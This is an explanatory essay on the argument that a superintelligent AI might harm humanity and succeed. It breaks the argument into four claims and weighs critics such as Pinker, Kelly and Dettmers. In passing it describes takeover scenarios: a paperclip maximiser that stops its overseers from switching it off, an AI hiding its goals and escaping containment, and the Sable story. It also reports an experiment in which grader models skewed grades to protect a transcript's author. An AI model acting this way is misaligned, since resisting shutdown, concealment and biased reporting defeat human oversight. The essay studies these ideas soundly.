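# The argument that a superintelligent AI might want to harm humanity and would succeed, and what its critics have to justify

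## The argument, its four claims and the terms it uses

The superintelligence argument is that if people build an AI system far more capable than any human, the system might pursue goals that harm humanity and, if it did, would probably succeed. Harm here means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over humanity's future. The argument belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea around 1960. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

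Proponents, who accept the argument as a serious reason for concern, and critics, who reject it, agree on more than their public quarrels suggest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones. The speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether humanity could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the result is a good reason to split the argument into separate claims and ask which of them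 a given critic denies.

### What superintelligence means

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter for acting in the world. Stockfish, a top chess program, beats every human player but is nowhere near superintelligent, because chess is only one task. This debate uses "intelligence" in a practical sense. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the ability to predict and steer the world, which means working out what will happen and choosing actions that lead to a particular result (*Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, in their book's online supplement).

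The strongest systems of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, and they often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Proofs made with AI have settled famous open problems in mathematics. But these systems' abilities are still uneven, and they fall short of the definition of superintelligence, which requires outperforming humans by a wide margin at nearly all tasks. A common measure of this gap is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing.

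Definitions of superintelligence vary, and the choice of definition affects what proponents have to prove. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, sets a higher bar. It compares the system with humanity as a whole, across every strategically important activity, including war. On that definition it is close to a tautology that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but it is much harder for proponents to show that such a system is coming. Burden also observes that the problem can look hopeless partly because the definition already assumes that the machine outsmarts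 humanity at every turn. Comparing the system with the best individual humans avoids this problem. A system could outdo the best chemist, the best general and the best salesman and still might not be able to defeat eight billion people, who also own the power stations.

### The four claims and how they fit together

1. Possibility claim: the laws of physics and mathematics allow people to build a superintelligent system.
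2. Trajectory claim: AI progress, continuing roughly as it has, will reach superintelligence soon enough to matter.
3. Motive claim: if people built such a system, it might pursue goals that harm humanity, with or without malice.
4. Success claim: if it pursued such goals, it would probably achieve them against human resistance.

The possibility and trajectory claims concern whether a superintelligence will be built. The motive and success claims are conditionals, and together they imply that building one carries a real chance of catastrophe. That conclusion can be true even if nobody ever builds one, just as "if you drink this, you may die" can be true of a bottle nobody opens. But a danger that never arises calls for no action, so anyone who wants to base a policy on the argument needs all four claims.

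The claims also differ in strength. The trajectory claim implies the possibility claim, since superintelligence can't arrive if physics forbids it, but the reverse doesn't hold. The motive claim says only that a superintelligence "might" want to harm humanity, which is weaker than the "probably" in the success claim. "Existential catastrophe" covers two outcomes, so the conclusion is easier to establish than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of that book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they dispute whether that would mean extinction.

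Other authors divide the argument differently. Joe Carlsmith uses a longer chain of premises, and Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use only two.

### Four ways to reject the conclusion

A critic who denies the possibility claim is saying that superintelligence can never exist, which requires an equally strong reason, such as a physical law or a theorem that rules it out. The usual difficulty is explaining why the same reason doesn't rule out human brains. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, the blogger Scott Alexander complains about people who cite a mathematical result against machine intelligence and then cannot explain this.

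Denying the trajectory claim is more modest. The critic grants that a superintelligent machine could exist but predicts that progress will stall before reaching it, or will take so long that nobody alive need care. Like any forecast, this needs support. Critics often expect progress to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. They then have to say roughly where the inflection point lies (the point where growth starts to slow) and why the curve levels off below superintelligence rather than above it.

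The motive claim is only that a superintelligent AI might want to harm humanity, so showing that one could turn out harmless does not refute it. A critic has to show that harmful goals are very improbable. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI *must* come to want things. That is a fair objection to their book, which claims near-certainty, but it does not refute the weaker claim. The reviewer has since pointed to an Anthropic experiment that complicates the objection. AI models graded transcripts, and a grader with no stake in anything should not have cared what happened to the transcript's author. When the models read that a negative grade would get the author "punished", they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would bring the punishment, the share fell to 3%.

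Finally, a critic can accept that there will be a superintelligence with harmful goals but deny that it would win. Kraus (2025) leans this way in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He writes that intelligence is not the same as power, and points to tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, cheap AI monitors that read a suspect system's output, and the many other AI systems that might take humanity's side. The claim is that the superintelligence would "probably" win, so a critic who rejects it outright has to argue that humanity would have at least even odds. Arguing for a smaller chance than that lowers the overall risk but doesn't refute the argument.

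Anyone who makes any of these denials has a burden of justification, which is the duty to give reasons for a confident claim, because a confident denial is also a claim. Someone who says "I don't know whether it would want to harm us" has denied nothing, since not knowing is compatible with "might".

Sorting objections this way also shows that some don't dispute any of the four claims. Alexander lists several, including that past predictions of doom failed and that the real danger is something else, such as humans misusing AI. The first can make a person more cautious about forecasts in general, but it doesn't give a reason to reject any particular claim. The second is compatible with all four, because human misuse and a superintelligent AI could both be dangerous.

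### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to a book with a conditional title

Good worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that a capable enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He added a remedy: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

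The better-known version came six years later. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a term that today means accelerating progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

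Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the passage often leave that condition out. They also leave out the opening sentence of the argument's founding text, Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which urged haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

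Good's 1965 passage covers the four claims unevenly. It takes the possibility claim for granted and proposes a mechanism that would carry progress far past human level once the first machine exists. It addresses motive only with the word "docile" and gives no reason to expect that the machine would not be.

Burden describes Bostrom's 2014 book as bringing together the ideas about superintelligence developed up to then, among them the orthogonality thesis (high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival). Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, including its inhabitants, into paperclip factories, and it stops its overseers from switching it off because that would mean fewer paperclips.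 Limiting the number of paperclips does not obviously help. A system told to make exactly one million can never be perfectly sure it counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep recounting, and to turn the planet into counting equipment to become slightly more certain.

The weak point of the example is its assumption that Bostrom's machine would do everything it could to make achieving its single goal more likely, however small the gain. Burden observes that humans, the most general intelligence known, do not obviously behave like that, and that nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

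Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies now make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing the rules it follows, and nobody can predict from those numbers what it will do in a new setting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks trains it to pursue outcomes, and that those outcomes will resemble its makers' intentions about as closely as a taste for ice cream resembles evolution's "aim" of reproduction. In their view, a superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people and would defeat them. On Alexander's reading, most of the book's effort goes into the step from training to wrong goals. The supplement page *Resources for Chapter 1* shows that the opening chapter covers whether machines can surpass humans and whether intelligence has a practical limit,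 which is the possibility claim.

The full thesis, which Kraus quotes, is narrower than the title because it covers only a superintelligence built with something like current techniques and current understanding. It is just as strong about the outcome, which is that everyone on Earth *will* die. Kraus finds three questions unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend (the problem of alignment), whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds a superintelligence. The first two correspond to the motive and success claims. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of the case, also separates whether a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to take actions that wipe out humanity from whether it would be able to.

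The most systematic reconstruction comes from engineers who write safety cases, the structured arguments that industries such as aviation use to justify running a dangerous system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to set out the book's argument as a case for risk rather than safety. Its top claim is "If anyone builds ASI using current techniques, it causes civilisational catastrophe", where ASI is artificial superintelligence. Four subclaims support it, and the case needs all four.

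| Subclaim in Barrett and colleagues | What it asserts | Nearest of the four claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Ability grows with computing power and data, and no barrier blocks current methods before superintelligence | Possibility and trajectory |
| Unaligned | Developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals training produces; most goals reward power-seeking; indifference to humans is enough to kill them | Motive |
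| Overpowers | The system gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment | Success |
| Irreversible | Nobody gets a second try after extinction, and the system hides its goals until control is gone | Success, and the "permanent" in existential catastrophe |

The scheme is the engineers' own simplified reading, and "Reachable" does not fit it well, because a claim that begins "If anyone builds ASI" does not depend on whether anyone can. Reachability matters when someone has to make a decision. Barrett and colleagues help here by separating the risk argument from the case for the international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The treaty needs two further claims, that it is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now, and they judge that the book argues for these far less fully. They also suspect that nobody could answer every serious objection to the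 risk argument. That would be a much bigger problem for a proponent who claims certainty than for one who claims a real chance.

The word "irreversible", however, is a useful addition, because a superintelligence that seized control for a month and then lost it would have done terrible damage but would not have caused an existential catastrophe.

### How careless wording breaks the argument

People in this debate leave out much of their reasoning. Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI from the podcast and found that 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Speakers also left about two in five of their definitions implicit. Listeners fill these gaps themselves, often with a stronger claim than the speaker could defend.

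The motive claim supports only the conclusion that a superintelligent AI might turn on humanity, and how likely that is needs its own argument. Replacing "might" with "would" gives proponents more confidence than they have justified. It also makes the critics' job too easy, since one plausible story in which the AI is friendly refutes "would" but not "might". Some proponents do mean "would". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon, whereas Alexander gives 5 to 30% as the range among more moderate people in AI safety. A proponent who thinks the chance is 95% has to argue for that number. "Might" also has to mean more than a nonzero chance, because a one-in-a-billion chance would fit the word without giving anyone a reason to worry.

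Nothing in physics forbids superintelligence, but the same is true of a city on Mars, so this doesn't show that superintelligence is coming. That depends on how AI progress continues. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence with aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, which also once seemed out of reach. The comparison is a good answer to someone who says superintelligence is impossible, but it gives no date. The trajectory claim has to rest on their other grounds, which include the stated plans of AI companies and the prospect of AI systems doing AI research.

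The word "want" causes the most confusion. "The AI would want to kill us" sounds like hatred, and a listener who finds a hateful computer absurd stops listening. A better sentence is "The AI might steer towards some outcome of its own, and people might die because of how it got there." Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" in the way someone might say the chess engine Stockfish "wants" to win, because it defends its pieces, lays traps and finds another route when an opponent blocks the first. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behavior, meaning persistently changing the world to produce a specific long-term result. Anyone can check for it by watching what a system does, without settling whether it feels anything.

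### What the argument does not depend on

The argument does not depend on consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could work without subjective experience, much as a robot arm works without blood, but they say nothing in the book depends on this guess. To challenge the four claims by proving that machines can never feel anything, a critic would also have to show that prediction and steering require feeling.

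The argument also doesn't depend on malice. MIRI compares how a superintelligence might treat people to how a builder clears crabgrass from a site, with nothing against it. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) had already granted that artificial agents have no evolutionary history to give them a lust for power. It warned instead that more resources help with nearly every goal, and that humanity is using a lot of them.

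A sudden jump in ability is a harder case, because some proponents do expect one. In the story at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable starts as a company's product and conquers the world after a new technique makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander objects that the technique is an extra assumption that conveniently makes a gradual story abrupt. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, reaches customers anyway, and receives control of the economy because handing it over makes commercial sense. This scenario relies on the same claims about motive and success but has no sudden jump.

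The jump affects how confident a proponent can be. If ability climbs gradually, developers can study systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and correct their mistakes. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between the AIs people can safely study and the first ones that could kill everyone. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *The Problem* asks whether three years of work on near-human systems would change the conclusion, and gives disagreement about the speed of progress as part of the reason for rejecting MIRI's confident version. For the weaker version, which uses "might", the answer depends on what developers would do with those three years.

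## Whether "smarter than any human" has a clear meaning

Some critics of the superintelligence argument say that "smarter than any human" has no clear meaning, rather than that such a machine is impossible. If they are right, the argument fails regardless of the evidence, because nobody can forecast the arrival of a machine they can't describe. The best-known of these critics is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander has argued with him at greatest length.

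Their exchange began on September 20, 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport, and made his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker returned to the subject at far greater length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

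In the first argument of the September letter, which Alexander quotes in full, Pinker accuses the pessimists of treating intelligence as a quantity and extrapolating it from animals to dull humans to smart humans to AI to a superintelligence that knows everything. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, credits Pinker's November essay with the same view, that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins also asks Alexander "Smarter at what?", which is a fair question.

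Alexander says his argument needs only a common-sense idea of intelligence, by which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He adds that Pinker has been doubting further progress since GPT-2.

GPT-6 is clearly smarter than GPT-3 because it is better at practically everything GPT-3 could do. People and AI models are harder to compare, since each does well at things the other does badly. Alexander's examples therefore show that "smarter" has a clear meaning for some pairs of systems, but not what it would mean for an AI to be smarter than every human.

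### The 2022 debate with Aaronson

Pinker had made the same case in more detail four years earlier, in an essay that Scott Aaronson published with his own reply and Pinker's answer (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson 2022). Aaronson, a computer scientist known for work on quantum computing, was about to spend a year at OpenAI thinking about AI safety.

Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, whether a strategy is intelligent depends on both the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets"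 but no superintelligence.

The definition is close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares use, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If intelligence is always relative to a goal and an environment, people can still compare two systems one goal and one environment at a time, and the definition allows one system to come out ahead in nearly every comparison.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave an example. He imagined an AI that could say whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen, all working with thousands of copies of themselves. Aaronson thought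 that nearly anyone would call this group superintelligent.

One of Pinker's answers was that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, including quantum physics and world affairs. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker saw little value in an AI that could produce such advice in seconds. This objection works against a single sped-up physicist but much less well against Aaronson's group, which could include the best person in every field.

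Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, because searching a thousand times faster is negligible compared with the number of theories to search. Scientists succeed by narrowing the search to the right small set of theories. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for narrowing the search, and would also be faster.

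Pinker also argued that particle accelerators and clinical trials can't be rushed, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." That is true, and it matters for how much a superintelligence could achieve, including whether it could win a conflict. But human scientists have to wait for the same experiments, so the delay doesn't stop a superintelligence from being far better than they are, and the definition requires only that it outperform people.

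A month later, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and near-invulnerability, and would recognize it on sight. Engineers will keep building machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, he argued, but each will use its own technology, not a common "superpower." Pinker accepted that people could also define and recognize superintelligence, but denied that this made it coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable."

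Aaronson objected that these are different properties. A perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea, because people know what one would do, but physics rules it out. A square circle is incoherent. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, then Pinker's objection is about what anyone can build rather than about meaning, and it needs support from physics or engineering. Pinker answered that superintelligence corresponds to "no single actual phenomenon in the world" and is a projection of human imagination. Aaronson replied that a 19th-century skeptic could have objected in the same way to a device for doing calculations, playing music, ordering food and talking to friends, since those abilities seemed to have nothing in common. The idea would still have made sense, though the skeptic would have been right that the device would be hard to build.

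### Intelligence without a ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly had made a bolder version of the objection in 2017, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has no single dimension. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. No one has the evidence to do it. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but is dim in most other ways.

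Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better." This doesn't fit well with calling the concept meaningless. To make that prediction, which could turn out to be false, Kelly has to know what a machine that did everything better than people would be like.

Kelly makes this prediction because he thinks engineering always involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialized ones, as a Swiss Army knife loses to a set of proper tools. But an AI only has to beat people to be superintelligent, not specialized machines. A general system could lose every game to Stockfish and still be far better at chess than any human. It could also run Stockfish, just as a person can use a calculator.

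Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, gives a more careful defense of the claim that intelligence isn't a quantity. Brock relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that amounts of a real quantity, such as length, add up to larger amounts. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to the average of a group, so someone with a score of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

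This is a good objection to anyone who extrapolates a trend in "amounts of intelligence". Brock's targets include the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary school student and a smart high schooler. But the Mohs scale also shows that people can learn a lot from a ranking without measuring a quantity. Diamond would scratch every other mineral on the scale even if nobody had ever found a unit of hardness.

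### Two systems and five tasks

These invented scores, out of 100, compare two AI systems with the best human on each of five tests to show what the argument needs.

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Designing experiments | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Writing software | 75 | 90 | 98 |
| Persuading people | 80 | 88 | 55 |
| Planning a long project | 72 | 84 | 40 |
| Breaking into computer networks | 68 | 86 | 97 |

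If system A beats the best human at every task, then "A is smarter than any human at these tasks" has a clear meaning, however many dimensions intelligence has. A comes out ahead no matter how much weight each task gets. The units don't matter either, because A would still be ahead on every task if the examiners stretched the scale for persuasion or compressed the one for software.

For System B, by contrast, the ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted. With equal weights, B averages 77 and the humans average 73, so B looks smarter. If persuasion and planning count double, B's average drops to about 69 and the humans' rises to about 74. The scores don't show which weighting to use, so Pinker and Kelly are right here that the question of which is smarter has no clear answer.

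Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, in which some pairs can't be ranked. System A ranks above the best humans, but System B can't be ranked against them, just as a squirrel can't be ranked against a person. The superintelligence argument uses only the idea of a system that ranks above people roughly as System A does, so it doesn't require every mind to fit on a single scale.

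*Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI (Feb 2023)* (2023), a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes Pinker as saying that we have, and probably always will have, "devices that exceed humans in some challenges and not in others." He is predicting that every AI will probably be like System B. This forecast has a clear meaning, and an AI like System A would prove it wrong.

Real cases will be less tidy than the table. A superintelligence has to be *far* better than the best humans, and a ranking doesn't show how far apart two systems are. People can still measure the gap on each task without a unit common to all tasks, for example by how often a chess program beats the world champion or how many hours an engineer would need to match an AI's work. The definition also covers "nearly all" tasks that "matter for acting in the world", and people can disagree about both phrases. Persuasion is presumably one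 of the tasks that matter, unlike remembering acorns, so a system like A that was hopeless at persuasion would be a borderline case. Many useful words, such as "adult", also have borderline cases.

An AI may not need to meet the full definition to be dangerous. System B is poor at planning and persuasion, but it is far better than people at breaking into computer networks, and it might find people to help with the rest. Whether it could defeat humanity depends on which abilities decide such a conflict. The argument is clearest for a system that meets the full definition, but a critic who shows that AI will always have some weakness hasn't yet shown that the weakness would protect humanity.

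### Whether abilities improve together

The idea of System A is clear, but that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build it. If every ability needs its own invention, as Pinker suggests when he talks about gadgets, engineers would have to beat humans at thousands of tasks one by one. In the comments on the second debate, Aaronson quotes Pinker's example of driving, a seemingly simple task that many companies had failed to automate despite huge investment. "Now multiply this by all the tasks you'd include," Pinker wrote. But if many abilities improve together, multiplying the difficulty of one task by the number of tasks overestimates the total difficulty.

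In humans, different mental abilities do go together. Brock recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on the rest. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences between people but considers it irrelevant to AI. In a podcast conversation, Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he complains that people borrow the idea from IQ testing and then imagine purifying it and putting more of it into a computer.

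Alexander replies that the pattern isn't unique to humans, and cites research on rats, primates and birds. In the primate study, *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011), Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected published reports of five kinds of behavior in 62 species: inventing new behaviors, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. After correcting for how much scientists watch each species, they found that species with many reports of one behavior tended to have many reports of the others. Species with higher combined scores also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning tests.

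So Kelly's list of animals understates the evidence for a rough ranking, at least among primates. The bird study, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), supports less than Alexander takes from it. Evan MacLean and colleagues gave 36 species of mammals and birds two tasks that tested whether an animal could hold back from an obvious but wrong move, such as reaching straight for food behind a transparent barrier. Two tests of self-control can't show that abilities in general go together. And even with a strong general factor, a squirrel could still be better than a chimpanzee at finding acorns.

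Animal brains also share an evolutionary history and are made of the same kind of cells, which may explain why their abilities go together. Computers' abilities needn't go together. Pinker pointed out that in the 1970s a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any human. Digit recall is part of many IQ tests, but that program couldn't do anything else. He also said it made no sense to ask for the IQ of AlphaGo, a program that plays only the board game Go.

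He is right about those programs. But a general factor describes a particular group of test-takers, and the relevant group here is broadly trained AI models, not all software. Alexander says that among these models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in the extra skills.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single capability index. Anson Ho and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

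1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

When a model's capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. As C rises above the difficulty, the predicted score approaches 100%. A model has the same C on every benchmark, whether the questions are about mathematics, programming or science. If skill in one subject were unrelated to skill in another, a single number would predict scores badly.

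The index is limited evidence against Pinker. Companies train their models on many of the skills that benchmarks test, so some of the correlation may come from companies improving many skills separately at the same time. Newer models also tend to have more computing power and better data, and any two things that improve every year will correlate. Still, one training process now improves many abilities, whereas chess, translation and driving used to have separate programs. This makes a system like A easier to reach than Pinker's multiplication implies.

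The improvement has been very uneven. In the first debate that Aaronson published, Pinker called GPT-3 "unquestionably awesome" at extrapolating text. Yet Alexander recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the same model couldn't say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could do the sum, but even the strongest systems of late 2026 are still uneven.

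An AI can improve at every task and still be much better at some than at others. But this unevenness exposes a gap in Alexander's argument from GPT-3 to GPT-9. Suppose that System B's successors score 45, 47 and 48 at planning, approaching 50 but never reaching it. Each model would be smarter than the last, but none would match the best human's score of 72. Alexander grants that progress will eventually level off and says there is no compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point. That may be right, but it is a claim about how AI will progress, which the meaning of "smarter" can't establish.

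For the same reason, an average is a poor guide to when superintelligence will arrive. System B already beats the humans on the equal-weight average, despite a planning score of 40. Under the definition, superintelligence arrives only when the last important ability passes human level by a wide margin, so a forecaster who watches only a combined index could announce it years too early. The forecaster could also miss a system whose one or two strongest abilities already make it dangerous.

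## How to test the claim that superintelligence is impossible

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that we have "no idea how to create such machines", that nobody knows whether they are possible, and that if they are, building them would take many key technical innovations beyond today's systems. People use the word "impossible" for all three points, but the first is a claim about methods, the second is an admission of ignorance about what nature allows, and the third is a rough forecast.

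| What "impossible" can mean | An example from elsewhere | What follows if it is true of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Against logic or mathematics | A program that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop | The possibility claim is false and the argument fails |
| Against physics | A signal that travels faster than light | The possibility claim is false and the argument fails |
| Out of reach of known methods | A flying machine in 1850 | The possibility claim stands; the trajectory claim depends on new methods |
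| Out of reach by a given date | A city on Mars by 2035 | The danger begins later |

Only a result from logic or physics would defeat the argument outright, and it would have to cover every machine people could build, including ones quite unlike today's computers. An argument about the limits of particular methods weakens the trajectory claim only to the extent that there is reason to think nobody will find other methods.

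Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly separate the possibility of non-biological intelligence from the time frame of a prediction and from the path that technology takes. They also point out that in 2009 Bostrom made what he called "posthumanity", a radical transformation of humanity by technology, conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technologically feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed, so proponents also have to argue that superintelligence is possible.

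Physics can settle whether something is possible when people understand the relevant laws well. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with a worry from 1945 that testing an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction would sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. A critic who says that superintelligence is physically impossible needs a similar calculation, and nobody has produced one.

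### The argument from the existence of brains

Cegłowski rejects the superintelligence argument but lists its premises fairly. Thinking minds exist. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter, so people with enough knowledge and technology could copy its structure in electronics. Many other kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. His last two premises, that an electronic mind would run at electronic speed and that it would want to improve itself, concern what happens after someone builds one.

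The first two premises show that matter can think at a human level. A critic who disagrees has to say what the brain has that no machine could have. Religious believers may answer that it has a soul. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. But even if Penrose is right, the brain uses that physics somehow, and people might learn to build machines that use it too.

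Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but showing that superintelligence is possible takes a further step. In Cegłowski's analogy, someone who saw a cheetah run before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, yet a motorcycle does. Evolution could never have produced a motorcycle directly, and there may be minds far smarter than ours that it could not have produced either.

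One way to test the claim is to ask why human brains stopped growing. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a firm critic of the idea of superintelligence, addresses this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). He argues that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and that her gut could not extract enough energy from food if those brains were any larger. He offers this as proof that intelligence runs into physical limits. But if he is right about the cause, the limit comes from digestion and doesn't apply to a machine powered by the electricity grid.

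A machine that matched the best human in every field could also do things that no human can. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list several in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Its owners could run the machine faster on better hardware, copy it along with everything it had learned, and let the copies share new lessons directly. Aaronson's argument about a sped-up Einstein relied on the same advantages. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They don't know where it would level off, and neither does Cegłowski, who says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty thousand times as smart.

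Mathematics doesn't put a ceiling at the human level either. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's authors, defined a score for general intelligence in 2007:

score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments count for more. One theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computing power. Crude approximations, however, need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each small gain. Agents that score far above people are therefore logically possible, but this doesn't show that anyone could get enough computing power to build one.

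### How much computation physics allows

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least k × T × ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum.

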